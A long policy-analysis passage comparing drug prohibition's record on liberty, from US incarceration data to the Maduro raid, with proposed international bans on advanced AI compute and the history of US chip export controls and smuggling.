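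The critics have the stronger legal case. The government's factual claims are hard to check because it destroys most of the evidence and has rarely named the people it killed. After an attack in October 2025, it sent two survivors home to Ecuador and Colombia instead of prosecuting them. Ecuador released its citizen after finding no evidence that he had committed a crime there. An American court would almost certainly have sentenced convicted smugglers to prison rather than death. Girelli and colleagues list the United States among countries that retain the death penalty for some drug offences but have sentenced no one to death for them in the past five years.

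Whether the strikes reduce the drug supply is also in dispute. Trump has said that drug traffic by sea has fallen by more than 90%, but his administration has not published data that outsiders could check. The boats in these waters carry mainly cocaine, while most American overdose deaths involve fentanyl, which comes mostly overland from Mexico. The strikes make smuggling more dangerous, but Caulkins and Reuter's reasoning about smugglers' risks suggests that the added danger should barely affect the street price.

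### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed military sites around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York. Dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban security personnel died. Prosecutors had first charged Maduro in 2020 with conspiring to ship cocaine to the United States. He pleaded not guilty.

The administration presented the raid as an arrest that needed military protection. Its lawyers relied on the president's constitutional powers and on a 1989 Justice Department opinion that the president may order arrests abroad even if they breach international law. Later that year, the United States invaded Panama and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, whom an American jury convicted of drug trafficking. The administration also argued that Maduro had no head-of-state immunity because it did not recognise him as Venezuela's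 lawful president.

Critics answered that the UN Charter forbids force on another country's territory except in self-defence or with Security Council approval, and that an indictment doesn't meet either exception. The raid also conflicts with the 1988 drug convention, which both countries have joined and which forbids members from policing each other's territory.

These objections may not help Maduro in court. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an abduction does not in itself prevent a trial. Drug Enforcement Administration agents had arranged the kidnapping of a Mexican doctor they suspected of helping drug traffickers torture one of their colleagues. The ruling removed one of the main legal obstacles to this kind of operation.

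The revised charges against Maduro also weakened one of the terrorist designations. In November 2025 the State Department had listed the Cartel de los Soles as a terrorist organisation headed by Maduro. The new indictment instead described it as a system of patronage among corrupt officials, which is much closer to how most Venezuela specialists had understood the term.

Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and began the cooperation that got Venezuela off Washington's list of countries failing on drugs. The boat strikes, which were partly meant to put pressure on Maduro's government, continued after the raid that removed him. They killed about 115 people before the raid and more than that after it.

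## How far the ban itself caused the loss of liberty

Any of several factors other than the ban could have caused much of the loss of liberty under drug prohibition. People who cite prohibition as a warning usually blame the ban itself. They argue that when a government fails to suppress a trade that buyers and sellers both want, it responds with longer sentences and wider police powers, and ends up taking away far more liberty than it planned to. But violent crime was also rising in some of the countries thatifentforced prohibition, politicians were winning elections by promising to be tough, and some of the worst abuses happened where courts and police were already weak.

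Comparing countries that joined the same treaties can show whether the treaties led governments to enforce their drug laws harshly. It shows much less about the effect of national bans, because all these countries have bans.

### Six countries under the same treaties

Portugal, the Netherlands, Sweden, Japan, Singapore and the United States have all joined the three UN drug conventions. The table gives their drug laws and rough prison rates in the first half of the 2020s. The rates cover people held for any crime, including those awaiting trial.

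| Country | Maximum penalty for a user | Maximum for trafficking | Prisoners per 100,000 people | Notable police powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | a fine or similar sanction, for about ten days' supply | 12 years in ordinary cases | 115 | seizing drugs and sending the user to a commission |
| Netherlands | none in practice for 5 grams of cannabis, a year for hard drugs | 12 years | 65 | frequent phone taps |
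| Sweden | six months for minor offences | 10 years | 85 | blood and urine tests on suspicion of use |
| Japan | 10 years for methamphetamine | life | 35 | holding suspects for up to 23 days before charge |
| Singapore | 10 years | death | 170 | searches without a warrant, detention without trial |
| United States | one year for a first federal offence, state laws vary | life in practice, death on paper | 540 | pretext traffic stops, civil forfeiture |

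Since July 2001 Portugal has not treated possession for personal use as a crime. Police still confiscate the drugs, and local commissions can fine users or steer them towards treatment. Drug offenders fell from over 40% of Portuguese prisoners around the turn of the century to about a fifth a decade later. Decriminalisation cannot directly explain most of this fall, because Portugal had jailed few people for possession alone. Hannah Laqueur found that imprisonment for trafficking fell by almost half although the trafficking law had not changed, so police and judges were probably applying it more leniently.

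A country can have mild penalties and intrusive investigations at the same time. The Netherlands accepted the 1988 convention's clauses on prosecutors' discretion only as far as they fitted Dutch policy, and its prosecutors let "coffee shops" sell small amounts of cannabis. Yet Dutch police tapped about 26,000 phone numbers in 2008, in a country of 16 million people, while American courts reported about 1,900 wiretap orders that year. One order can cover several phones, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

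Sweden made drug use itself an offence in 1988. In 1993 it raised the maximum penalty from a fine to six months in prison, largely because Swedish police may take blood and urine samples only from people suspected of an offence that carries prison. The change allowed police to test users, but few users went to prison as a result.

Japan has some of the harshest drug laws of any democracy, and in December 2024 it made cannabis use a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. It still has few prisoners, because drug use and crime in general are rare and courts usually suspend a first sentence. Singapore's law presumes that anyone carrying more than two grams of heroin is a trafficker unless the defendant proves otherwise. Singapore's power to detain people without trial is older than its modern drug law. It dates from 1955, when the colonial government was fighting communists and secret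 societies.

The drug treaties help explain what the six countries have in common. None of them lets shops sell heroin, and all of them prosecute suppliers, confiscate proceeds and make banks report suspicious customers. But because all six have joined the treaties, the treaties cannot explain why the United States locks up about fifteen times as many people per head as Japan, or why Singapore hangs traffickers. The financial powers spread quickly after the 1988 convention, so the treaties probably influenced those more than they influenced prison sentences. Even there, American law mostly influenced the convention rather than the reverse, because Congress passed its money-laundering law two years earlier.

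American states share a federal drug law as well as the treaties, but they also differ widely in how much of their prison population is held for drug offences. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow 2025), the latest official count, reports that at the end of 2022 drug offenders made up about 2% of state prisoners in Alaska and California but 31% in Idaho. Those shares imply that Idaho, with about two million people, held roughly 2,800 drug prisoners, while California, with 39 million, held roughly 2,300. The count leaves out county jails, where California keeps many minor offenders, but that would not explain the opposite trends in South Dakota and New York. The drug share rose in South Dakota from under 14% in 2000 to 36% in 2023, while it fell in New York, according to *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner 2026).

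### Drug sentences and American prisons

Congress passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act in October 1986, four months after the basketball player Len Bias died from taking cocaine. It set minimum sentences that depend on the weight of the drug:

| Minimum sentence | Crack | Powder cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 grams | 500 grams |
| 10 years | 50 grams | 5,000 grams |

Under the 100-to-1 ratio, a street dealer who cooked a few grams of powder cocaine with baking soda to make crack risked the same minimum sentence as a wholesaler with half a kilogram of powder. About four fifths of the people federal courts sentenced for crack in 2009 were Black.

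A defendant can often avoid a federal mandatory minimum sentence by informing on others. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2026), 61% of federal prisoners, across all crimes, were convicted of an offence that carries a mandatory minimum, and about one in eight of those got relief from it for helping prosecutors.

States passed tough sentencing laws too. The chance that a drug arrest would lead to prison rose by 447% between 1980 and 1992, an increase the Open Society Foundations attribute largely to these laws.

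Most American prisoners are not held for drug offences. Mueller and Kluckow put the share who are at 13% of state prisoners at the end of 2022 and 45% of federal prisoners in September 2023. State prisons hold far more people, so the combined share is about 17%. Sawyer and colleagues also include local jails, and count 362,000 people held for drug offences, about one in five of everyone in prison or jail.

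The law professor John Pfaff used figures of this kind to attack the common belief that the drug war filled America's prisons. Pfaff (2015), in *The War on Drugs and Prison Growth*, broke down the growth of state prisons by the prisoner's most serious offence:

| Offence | Thousands of prisoners, 1980 | 1990 | 2009 | Share of growth, 1980–90 (%) | Share of growth, 1990–2009 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
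| Drug | 19 | 149 | 242 | 33 | 14 |
| Violent | 173 | 317 | 724 | 36 | 60 |
| Property | 89 | 174 | 261 | 22 | 13 |
| Other | 12 | 46 | 135 | 9 | 13 |

Over the whole period, drug offenders account for 21% of the growth. If states had sent nobody to prison for drugs and nothing else had changed, they would have held 1.12 million people in 2009 instead of 1.36 million. Pfaff also tested some indirect routes, and found that failed drug tests accounted for only about 9% of prisoners returned for breaking parole. Since at least the early 1990s, prison populations grew mainly because prosecutors filed felony charges against a larger share of the people police arrested.

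Brookings' *Drug offenders in American prisons* replies that a count of prisoners on one day misses most of the people who serve short terms. Suppose a state imprisons 100 drug offenders and 100 violent offenders every year, and the drug offenders serve one year each while the violent offenders serve ten. After a decade it holds 100 drug offenders and 1,000 violent ones, so drug offenders are half of those it admits but only 9% of those it holds. In reality, drug offenders made up about a fifth of prisoners, but drug crimes accounted for 31% of prison admissions between 1993 and 2009, a larger share than violent crimes.

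Pfaff had also tested this by following individuals through the prisons of eight states from 2000 to 2012. Of 1.44 million people, 21% went to prison only for drugs, and another 5% went at different times for drugs and for other offenses. Brookings counted admissions, included federal prisons and covered an earlier period, so the two results differ less than they seem to. Drug offenders were perhaps a fifth to a third of the people going to prison.

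Far more people were arrested for drug offences than were sent to prison for them. Between 1993 and 2011 American police made 30 million drug arrests, 24 million of them for possession, while prisons recorded three million admissions for drug offences. Most of these arrests led to a night in jail, a fine or a criminal record. A record could do lasting damage. In 1996 Congress barred people with drug felonies from welfare and food stamps unless their state opted out, and in 1998 it cut off federal aid to students with drug convictions. About 23,000 students lost grants this way in a single year. No other type of crime automatically disqualified a student from federal aid.

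Pfaff is therefore right that ending drug sentences would not have prevented mass imprisonment, while Brookings is right that prison figures understate how many lives drug enforcement disrupted.

Pfaff's method also leaves out violence that the ban causes. A dealer who shoots a rival counts as a violent offender, although the killing might not have happened in a legal market. Pfaff acknowledged this in the article, and again in Fordham Law News' *Jeff Sessions’s War on Drugs Will Be Less Consequential Than Many Believe* (2017). The criminologist Paul Goldstein and colleagues examined 414 killings in New York City in 1988, at the height of the crack epidemic, and attributed 39% to the workings of the drug trade. Few places were ever that bad, so the national share must be much lower, but some of the prisoners in Pfaff's "violent" row should still be counted as imprisoned because of the drug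 ban.

### Crime, race and votes

Rising violence is a serious rival explanation for the loss of liberty in the United States. According to *Beyond the New Jim Crow* (Forman, 2012), reported street crime quadrupled between 1959 and 1971, and the murder rate doubled between 1963 and 1974. The prison boom began soon afterwards, and violent offenders account for more than half of it.

Violence is a weaker explanation for drug enforcement in particular. During the 1980s the number of state prisoners held for violence rose by 83%, while those held for drugs rose nearly eightfold. After 1991 violent crime fell steadily, yet drug arrests kept rising until 2006. Fear of violence probably made legislators willing to punish everyone more harshly, but something specific to drugs must account for the rest.

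The legal scholar Michelle Alexander attributed the loss of liberty to race. In *The New Jim Crow*, she argued that mass imprisonment, driven by the drug war, replaced legal segregation as a way of keeping Black Americans in a lower caste. There is direct evidence that President Nixon had racial motives. His aide H.R. Haldeman recorded that Nixon considered Black people the real problem and wanted a system that recognised this without appearing to.

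James Forman Jr., a law professor and former public defender in Washington, D.C., finds much truth in this account but thinks it leaves out what many Black citizens wanted. In the late 1960s, Black activists in Harlem campaigned for what became New York's Rockefeller drug laws, some of the harshest in the country. New York City's leading Black newspaper called for mandatory life sentences for hard-drug dealers who were not addicts.

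Washington is the best test, because it was a majority-Black city that could write its own sentencing laws. In the mid-1970s a white council member proposed decriminalising marijuana, and most of the opposition came from Black council members and church leaders, who had just lived through a heroin epidemic. Forman said in Democracy Now!'s *James Forman Jr. on “Locking Up Our Own”* that the share of people entering the city's jail who were addicts rose from 4% in 1963 to 45% by the end of the decade. In 1982 the city's voters approved mandatory minimum sentences for drug dealers by 72% to 28%. The city's imprisonment rate came to resemble that of cities where Black residents had far less power.

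The test is imperfect because federal prosecutors handled most adult cases in Washington and the president appointed its judges. Forman also argues in *Locking Up Our Own* that Black leaders wanted jobs, schools and housing as well as police, but mostly got police. Hutchinson, responding to the book, says the evidence of Black support complicates race-based accounts only "on the surface". Forman presents the book as adding to Alexander's account, not rebutting it.

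Washington shows that a government can impose harsh drug penalties without white voters demanding them. Its residents were reacting to addiction and killings around them, some of which came from the illegal trade. The ban therefore partly explains the penalties, because it helped create the disorder that voters asked the police to suppress.

Race seems to explain who went to prison for drugs better than it explains why drug laws became harsh, and the racial makeup of drug prisoners has since changed. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of Black state prisoners held for drug offenses fell from 105,600 to 34,100, while the number of white ones fell from 69,500 to 53,400 (comparing Pfaff's figures with those of Mueller and Kluckow). The federal ban and the treaties stayed in force throughout.

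### Penalties come down more easily than powers

Drug penalties have often fallen, so enforcement does not only get stricter. In 1994 the council of Washington, D.C., abolished mandatory minimum sentences for nonviolent drug offences, twelve years after voters had adopted them, because members thought the sentences had "failed to deter drug use and drug sales".

Congress took longer to ease the penalties for crack. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the amounts that trigger the five- and ten-year minimum sentences to 28 and 280 grams, which cut the powder-to-crack ratio from 100-to-1 to about 18-to-1. In 2018 Congress extended the change to people already in prison. The Office of Justice Programs' *24% Fewer Persons Were in Federal Prison for Drug Offenses in 2018 Than in 2013* reports that federal prisons held 94,613 drug offenders in 2013 and 71,555 in 2018. The number had fallen to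 64,600 by September 2023. Only 4% of drug traffickers in federal prison are now there for crack, while 56% are there for methamphetamine.

The change was even greater in state prisons, where the number of drug offenders fell 45%, from about 237,000 in 2010 to 131,000 at the end of 2022. The total number of state prisoners fell 24% over the same period. Drug offenders accounted for about a fifth of the growth in the state prison population up to 2009 but about a third of the decline since, perhaps because releasing them is politically easier than releasing people convicted of violence.

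Voters who loosen drug laws can also change their minds. Oregon's voters decriminalised possession of all drugs in November 2020. Users then faced a $100 ticket, which they could cancel by phoning for a health screening, but few did. Fentanyl reached the state at about the same time, overdose deaths rose and people used drugs openly in Portland's streets. The legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024, punishable by up to 180 days in jail. Most studies that allowed for fentanyl's arrival found no clear effect of decriminalisation on deaths, but legislators were responding at least as much to the open drug use.

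British Columbia followed a similar course. From January 2023 a federal exemption let adults there carry up to 2.5 grams of certain hard drugs. In May 2024 the Canadian government, at the province's request, made possession in public places illegal again, and the province let the exemption lapse in January 2026. In both places the reversal restored roughly the old penalties and went little further, which looks like ordinary democratic politics.

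Cannabis reform has lasted longer in the American states that legalised it, although federal law has changed more slowly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to finish moving cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III, the list for drugs with accepted medical uses and a lower potential for abuse. That step would ease research and cut taxes for cannabis businesses, but would not by itself legalise recreational sales under federal law.

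Investigative powers have proved much harder to reverse. No American legislature that cut drug sentences overturned the rule that lets police use a traffic violation as a pretext to stop a driver, or the anonymous-tip rule from *Gates*. Japan's first wiretap law, passed in 1999, covered only drugs, guns, organised killings and people-smuggling. In 2016 parliament extended it to crimes such as theft and fraud, much as Australia had widened its law three decades earlier.

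The difference probably comes from who bears the burden and who benefits. A long sentence has an obvious victim and shows up in the prison budget. A search power costs little, and most people subjected to it never sue. Detectives investigating murders also come to rely on it, and would want to keep it even if a legislature legalised every drug.

Legalising a drug can nevertheless leave police with fewer lawful reasons to use a search power they still hold. Police had long searched cars that smelled of cannabis. In September 2024 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the smell of burnt cannabis no longer justifies a search by itself, since adults may lawfully smoke it. Three months later the same court held that the smell of raw cannabis still does, because state law requires drivers to carry it in an odour-proof container. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that police need probable cause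 before using a dog trained to detect marijuana. Stanford researchers found that highway patrols in Colorado and Washington State searched far fewer cars after legalisation, while searches in a dozen other states did not fall in the same way.

### Changing the treaties

Governments have also tested how much flexibility the treaties allow. Bolivia had joined the 1961 convention without reserving a right to permit coca chewing, which millions of people in the Andes practise. After other governments blocked an amendment, Bolivia left the treaty at the start of 2012 and applied to rejoin with a reservation for coca. Objections from a third of the parties, 62 states, would have stopped it. Only 15 objected, including the United States, and Bolivia rejoined in early 2013.

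That changed only Bolivia's obligations. Bolivia then asked the World Health Organization to review whether coca leaf belongs in Schedule I. In late 2025 the WHO's expert committee recommended leaving it there. Cocaine is easy to extract from the leaf, which is enough under the treaty to justify control, even though the committee did not find that chewing the leaf did serious harm.

In March 2025 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to set up a panel of 19 independent experts to review the drug control system and recommend improvements. The vote was 30 to 3, with 18 abstentions, in a body that had traditionally decided by consensus. The United States, Russia and Argentina voted against. The panel can advise but cannot change a schedule or a treaty.

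Uruguay and Canada legalised cannabis for adults nationwide, although the 1961 convention limits its use to medicine and science. The International Narcotics Control Board objected, but neither country faced treaty sanctions. Treaties this weakly enforced are unlikely to have compelled other governments to adopt long sentences or armed raids. They may still matter more to a poor country that depends on American aid than to Canada.

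### Whether drug enforcement ended any democracy

Police and courts that were already weak or abusive explain much of the worst violence. In Thailand, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra declared a war on drugs in February 2003, and more than 2,000 people were killed within three months. A later official inquiry found that about half of the victims had no apparent link to drugs. Thai police had a long record of killing suspects with impunity, as Philippine police did before President Duterte began his drug war. Sweden is bound by the same treaties and has a fairly strict drug law, but it has had no comparable violence by police.

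In more than sixty years and well over a hundred countries, there is no clear case of drug enforcement by itself turning a democracy into an authoritarian state. Japan, Sweden, Portugal and the Netherlands all remain democracies. Thailand lost its democracy in 2006 to an army coup that had other causes, and Singapore's government was already dominant before it introduced the death penalty for trafficking in 1975.

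Mexico is a harder case, because a drug campaign gave its army a permanent role in policing. But the boldest recent change to its institutions, the 2024 reform that replaced appointed judges with elected ones, had little to do with drugs and followed a long quarrel between the governing party and the courts.

El Salvador is the clearest case of a democracy eroding through a campaign against crime. Its president, Nayib Bukele, suspended several constitutional rights in March 2022 and has since jailed more than 1% of the population, and in 2025 his party abolished presidential term limits. But the gangs he was fighting lived mainly on extortion, a crime with many victims and complainants. A popular crackdown can therefore erode a democracy without a ban on trade between willing buyers and sellers.

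Rulers have often used drug enforcement to justify taking power or to jail opponents. When Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's congress in 1992, he complained of judges who freed drug traffickers, though a guerrilla war gave him a much stronger pretext. In the Philippines, Senator Leila de Lima opened an inquiry into Duterte's drug killings in 2016. The government then charged her with taking money from drug dealers, largely on the word of convicted traffickers, and she spent more than six years in detention. Several witnesses later took back their testimony, and by June 2024 courts had thrown out all three cases. Drug charges were useful against her because such a case can rest on informants the government controls.

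## What a ban on advanced AI computing would have to police

No country bans the development of advanced AI, so any comparison with drug prohibition has to rely on proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed one, a draft treaty with commentary. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. The treaty would bar anyone from building such an AI, known as artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades.

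Most of the draft's limits apply to compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Developers train a model by using computer chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They can then train it further, called post-training, or run it to answer questions. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It measures chips against the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025 and has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

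### What the proposals forbid

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | lawful without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | lawful with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | forbidden |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | forbidden |
| Keeping up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent | lawful without monitoring |
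| Keeping more than that together | lawful only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research into better general-purpose AI, cheaper training or better AI chips | monitored or forbidden |
| Running existing models | lawful |
| AI for a specific use, such as medical diagnosis | lawful, with exemptions from the training limits if officials agree |

These limits are low. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and the largest training runs of that year used about 500 times that many. One objection is that the treaty would forbid a lot of harmless work, since those models caused no catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as guesses, chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

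Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, proposed a similar ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would let people keep at most eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands, as Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out. In a supplement to the book, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they admit that something would be lost, and note that nine such chips would cost at least $270,000. They would also ban research. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) thought the book had not proved that superintelligence would kill everyone, and thought less drastic measures might also help.

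An older proposal, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would rely more on the chips themselves, which would report directly to an international agency how much computing they do. Member states would agree on a limit, and the agency could lower it if training methods improved.

### Who could inspect, punish and attack

MIRI's draft would create a prohibition regime, because each government would have to stop private companies and individuals from breaking the limits. It leaves the penalties to national law, as the drug treaties mostly do. MIRI warns in the commentary that the penalties may need to be severe, and suggests in a footnote that states could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is making such an attempt.

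The international bodies would be much more powerful than those that oversee the drug treaties. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might join later, and a technical body would work under it. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show officials all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors, cameras or sensors would monitor every declared group of chips, and if this monitoring didn't show what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

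A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore keep watching the other with its own satellites and spies.

The head of the technical body could tighten the compute limits at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the whole council approved it. This resembles the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' power to add substances to its lists.

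The draft also allows force. Any member with credible evidence that a country or group is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member should normally try sanctions first, use no more force than necessary, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the attack only after it had happened.

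These rules would also apply to countries that never joined the treaty or that left it. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. MIRI argues that the ban could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. The 1988 drug convention, by contrast, bars members from policing one another's territory. The AI draft also provides for military force from the start, whereas in drug enforcement individual governments chose to use it.

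### From chip-making machines to users

How much policing a ban would need depends largely on where in the supply chain governments apply it.

| Stage | How many actors | How visible | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | one maker, ASML | each weighs about 200 tonnes | chips for phones and computers as well as AI |
| Making the chips | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory | large, well-known factories | phone chips, and running existing AI |
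| Large data centres | hundreds | satellites can see them | chatbots, science, weather forecasts |
| Small groups of chips | unknown, but many | hard to find below about 100 chips | small companies, universities, hobbyists |
| Researchers | about 5,000 at the leading companies, far more elsewhere | most have known employers | medicine, robotics and most of computing |
| Copies of weights | no limit | almost invisible | running models privately |
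| Users | hundreds of millions or more | mainly to the company running the model | nearly all of it |

A ban would need little policing at the top of the chip supply chain, because one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to rebuild the supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging chip industry, so controlling a few Western and Taiwanese companies would not be enough without China's cooperation.

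The draft treaty would track each AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a monitored building. Like drug precursors, AI chips have mostly lawful uses, but far fewer companies can make the chips. The same factories produce phone chips, which inspectors could tell from AI chips by their smaller memory and simpler circuits.

Large data centres are also easy to find. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 500 AI supercomputers found from public data alone. A government might hide one inside a mountain, but it would still need power. According to a calculation in the book's supplement, diesel generators for 10,000 chips would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day, and generators for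 200,000 chips would burn twenty truckloads.

Groups of chips quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. The next table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, and how soon after the treaty began Scher and colleagues would expect all groups of each size to be registered.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
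| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

Enforcement methods would change with size too. Satellites and electricity records can reveal the largest sites, but not a rack of 20 chips in an office. For groups of 16 to 100 chips, the proposed methods are compulsory registration, sales records, payments to owners who hand in their chips, monitoring of the black market, and sting operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers, as they do in drug cases.

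Gaming hardware makes the lower limit harder to enforce. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that some gaming chips can do part of the work of data-centre chips, and American export controls largely exempt them. At MIRI's conversion rate, 16 H100s equal between 48 and 160 home computers, so a large internet café might come close to the limit.

Research would be even harder to police. The commentary suggests that a few hundred people may be critical to building the most advanced models, and that governments could interview them, follow their careers and place auditors with their employers. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. But these methods depend on progress requiring large teams. The commentary acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

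### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, the amount needed after *t* months is:

C(t) = C(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, and the requirement halves every eight months. In four years it would halve six times, falling by a factor of 64 to about 1.6 × 10²². A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would no longer stop anyone from building that model. About five months later, the requirement would fall below 10²², and nobody would need approval for the training run.

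The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, and others. They gave a range of about 5 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues use a rounded version, in which the requirement falls threefold each year. The choice matters a lot over four years:

| Rate of improvement | Operations needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
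| halving every 14 months | 9.3 × 10²² | 68 days |
| halving every 8 months | 1.6 × 10²² | 11 days |
| threefold fall each year | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| halving every 5 months | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

Newer estimates of the rate differ. In 2025 Ho and other colleagues measured progress again by combining many tests of AI ability, and got somewhat faster rates than before. Later that year Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, whereas earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest depended on scale and came mainly from the transformer, a model design whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute.

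If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a low threshold would stay effective for longer than the usual figures suggest, because small training runs have improved more slowly than large ones. But progress can be uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of average improvement, and inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery after a ban.

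Governments could respond by lowering the limits. To keep pace with an eight-month halving time, they would have to cut the unmonitored allowance from 16 H100s to a quarter of one after four years. Many home computers are about that powerful, so officials would have to register them or inspect how people use them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, which is largely why they would ban research into better training methods. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would be possible "by acting soon."

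The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe, a judgement about the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to do much AI research. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. The authors had warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, a ban would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more intrusive.

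### How chip controls have fared

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are much narrower than the proposed treaty, because they are meant to keep the most powerful chips from one group of countries while the rest of the world buys as many as it can. They are still the best available evidence of how people get around limits on compute.

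Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because, like estimates of criminal money, they depend on guesses about what went undetected. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024 alone, with a central figure of 140,000.

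Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had exported or tried to export. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or a twentieth of the lowest estimate by Scher and colleagues. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

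Chips were smuggled even though very few companies make them. After a chip leaves the factory, it passes through server makers, distributors and resellers, and the controls depend on each of them knowing the real customer. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each chip to its destination, which should make diversion harder, but they would also have to find the chips that are already missing. A stock of 100,000 smuggled H100s could be split into more than 6,000 groups of 16, each too small to need monitoring.

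Chinese companies also found ways to use American chips without importing them, such as buying through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) described the concern that they were getting chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had required licences for such sales since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement came into doubt when another rule was later withdrawn. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied.

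Another way was to rent computing time from foreign data centres. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in Malaysia over the internet, and no chip had to enter China. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
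- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, which equals about 760 H100s.
- Connected data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among them.
- Exporters also need licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is an American company.
- Data centres that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

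At first sight, this case suggests that evasion widens the scope of a ban. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was meant to keep people from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. BIS added the five countries because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. The controls thus followed the trade from shipments to subsidiaries to rented access, much as drug laws followed displacement into precursors and banking.

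The full record is less one-sided:

| Date | Change in the American controls | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences for advanced chips sold to China | wider |
| November 2023 | licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | wider |
| January 2025 | plan for worldwide licensing, and controls on some weights | wider on paper |
| May 2025 | government announces that it will not enforce the plan | narrower |
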